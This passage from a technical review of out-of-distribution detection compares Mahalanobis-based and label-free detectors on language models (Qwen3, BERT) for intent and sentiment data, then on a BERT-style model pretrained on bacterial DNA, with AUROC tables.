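Larger models are better at detecting new intents, where frozen features had been weak. They don't improve the marginal distance on SST, where BERT is still the best of the four models. ReSCOPED does improve there, and the gap between the two detectors shrinks from 17.5 points on the smallest Qwen3 to 0.2 on the largest. On CLINC150 there was hardly any gap on Qwen3 to begin with.

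Barkley and colleagues write that their detectors rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. But the fine-tuned methods in their comparison, which reach at most 82.1% on CLINC150, adapt BERT without the intent labels. In the earlier study, BERT fine-tuned on the intents reached 97.9% with MD. Even frozen BERT reached 92.0% with RMD, which needs labels but no training, while the largest Qwen3 reached 90.3% without labels. Differences in how the two studies prepared the data could explain a point or two, but hardly the gap between 90.3% and 97.9%.

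The results agree with *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, which found that only a model with 65 billion parameters detected near-OOD texts satisfactorily without fine-tuning. Four billion parameters is small for a current language model, so larger models might close more of the gap.

Label-free detection is useful for language models because people send them open-ended requests that nobody has sorted into classes. A language model computes the necessary features while it processes a prompt, so a detector could reject the prompt or pass it to another system before the model generates any output. ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds on the largest Qwen3 model tested, and the marginal distance needs no second network.

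### DNA sequences

Pretraining helped least in genomics. Ren and colleagues pretrained a BERT-style model by hiding letters in unlabelled DNA sequences and training it to fill them in. It filled them in correctly 48% of the time. They then used the model to detect unfamiliar classes of bacteria. The figures are AUROC in percent at the end of training.

| Network | MD | RMD | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
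| Convolutional network, from scratch | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| BERT, frozen | 48.46 | 60.36 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |

On the frozen model, MD is slightly worse than chance, and both MD and RMD do worse than on the small network trained from scratch. Fine-tuning improves RMD by almost 12 points but MD by only 7.

The pretraining data may explain some of the difference from images and ordinary text. This model was pretrained only on the benchmark's own unlabelled sequences, whereas BERT, CLIP and the DINO networks were pretrained on large and varied collections. All 250-letter stretches of bacterial DNA also look much alike on the surface, so there is no change of style or source for a frozen model to detect.
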